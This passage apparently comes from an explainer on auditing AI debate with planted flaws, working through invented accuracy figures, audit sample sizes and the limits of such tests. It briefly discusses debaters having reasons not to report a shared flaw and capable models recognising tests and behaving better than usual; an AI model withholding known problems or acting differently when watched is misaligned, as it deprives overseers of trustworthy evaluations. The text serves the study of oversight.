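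As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose advocates raise 75 percent of the planted flaws. The judge is right in 90 percent of cases when someone raises the flaw and 35 percent when nobody does. The judge's accuracy on flawed answers is then

0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.7625

or about 76 percent. The table compares three possible improvements.

| Change | Flaws raised | Right when raised | Right when not raised | Overall accuracy |
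|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 90% | 35% | 76.25% |
| Better judging | 75% | 95% | 35% | 80% |
| Perfect judging of raised flaws | 75% | 100% | 35% | 83.75% |
| More flaws raised | 90% | 90% | 35% | 84.5% |

With these numbers, raising 90 percent of the flaws improves overall accuracy more than having a judge who handles every raised flaw correctly, because judging has less room to improve. This is true although one extra percentage point of judging accuracy adds 0.75 points to overall accuracy, while raising one more flaw in a hundred adds 0.55. If advocates already raised 95 percent of flaws and the judge got only 60 percent of those right, the overseer should work on the judge.

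The audit needs the unaltered answers because a judge who rejected everything would score 100 percent on the flawed ones. They also show how often the advocates invent flaws, which matters if the remedy is to add critics or reward longer lists of objections. The audit has to be fairly large. With 200 planted flaws, the estimate that advocates raise 75 percent of them has a margin of error of about six points. The 35 percent figure would be based on only 50 cases, with a margin of about 13 points.

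Even a large audit measures only how advocates treat the flaws it contains. McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot than the mistakes reviewers had already caught in ordinary use. They had also asked the programmers to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least a third of the time. A rate of 75 percent on flaws selected this way could be higher or lower than the rate for flaws a model makes by itself.

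Planted flaws usually give one debater an easy way to win, so they test whether debaters notice a flaw more than whether they are willing to report it. To test willingness, the overseer could plant a flaw that both debaters' answers share, or one that both have a reason not to mention. The overseer could also add a serious problem unrelated to the question, like the file of passwords, to see whether either debater reports it. Capable models may recognise such tests and behave better than usual, so the planted flaws need to look like problems that arise in ordinary work.

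None of these variations can test for a kind of flaw that nobody thought to plant. McAleese and colleagues also used mistakes that people had found in real work, which makes the test more natural but leaves out any mistake nobody has noticed yet.
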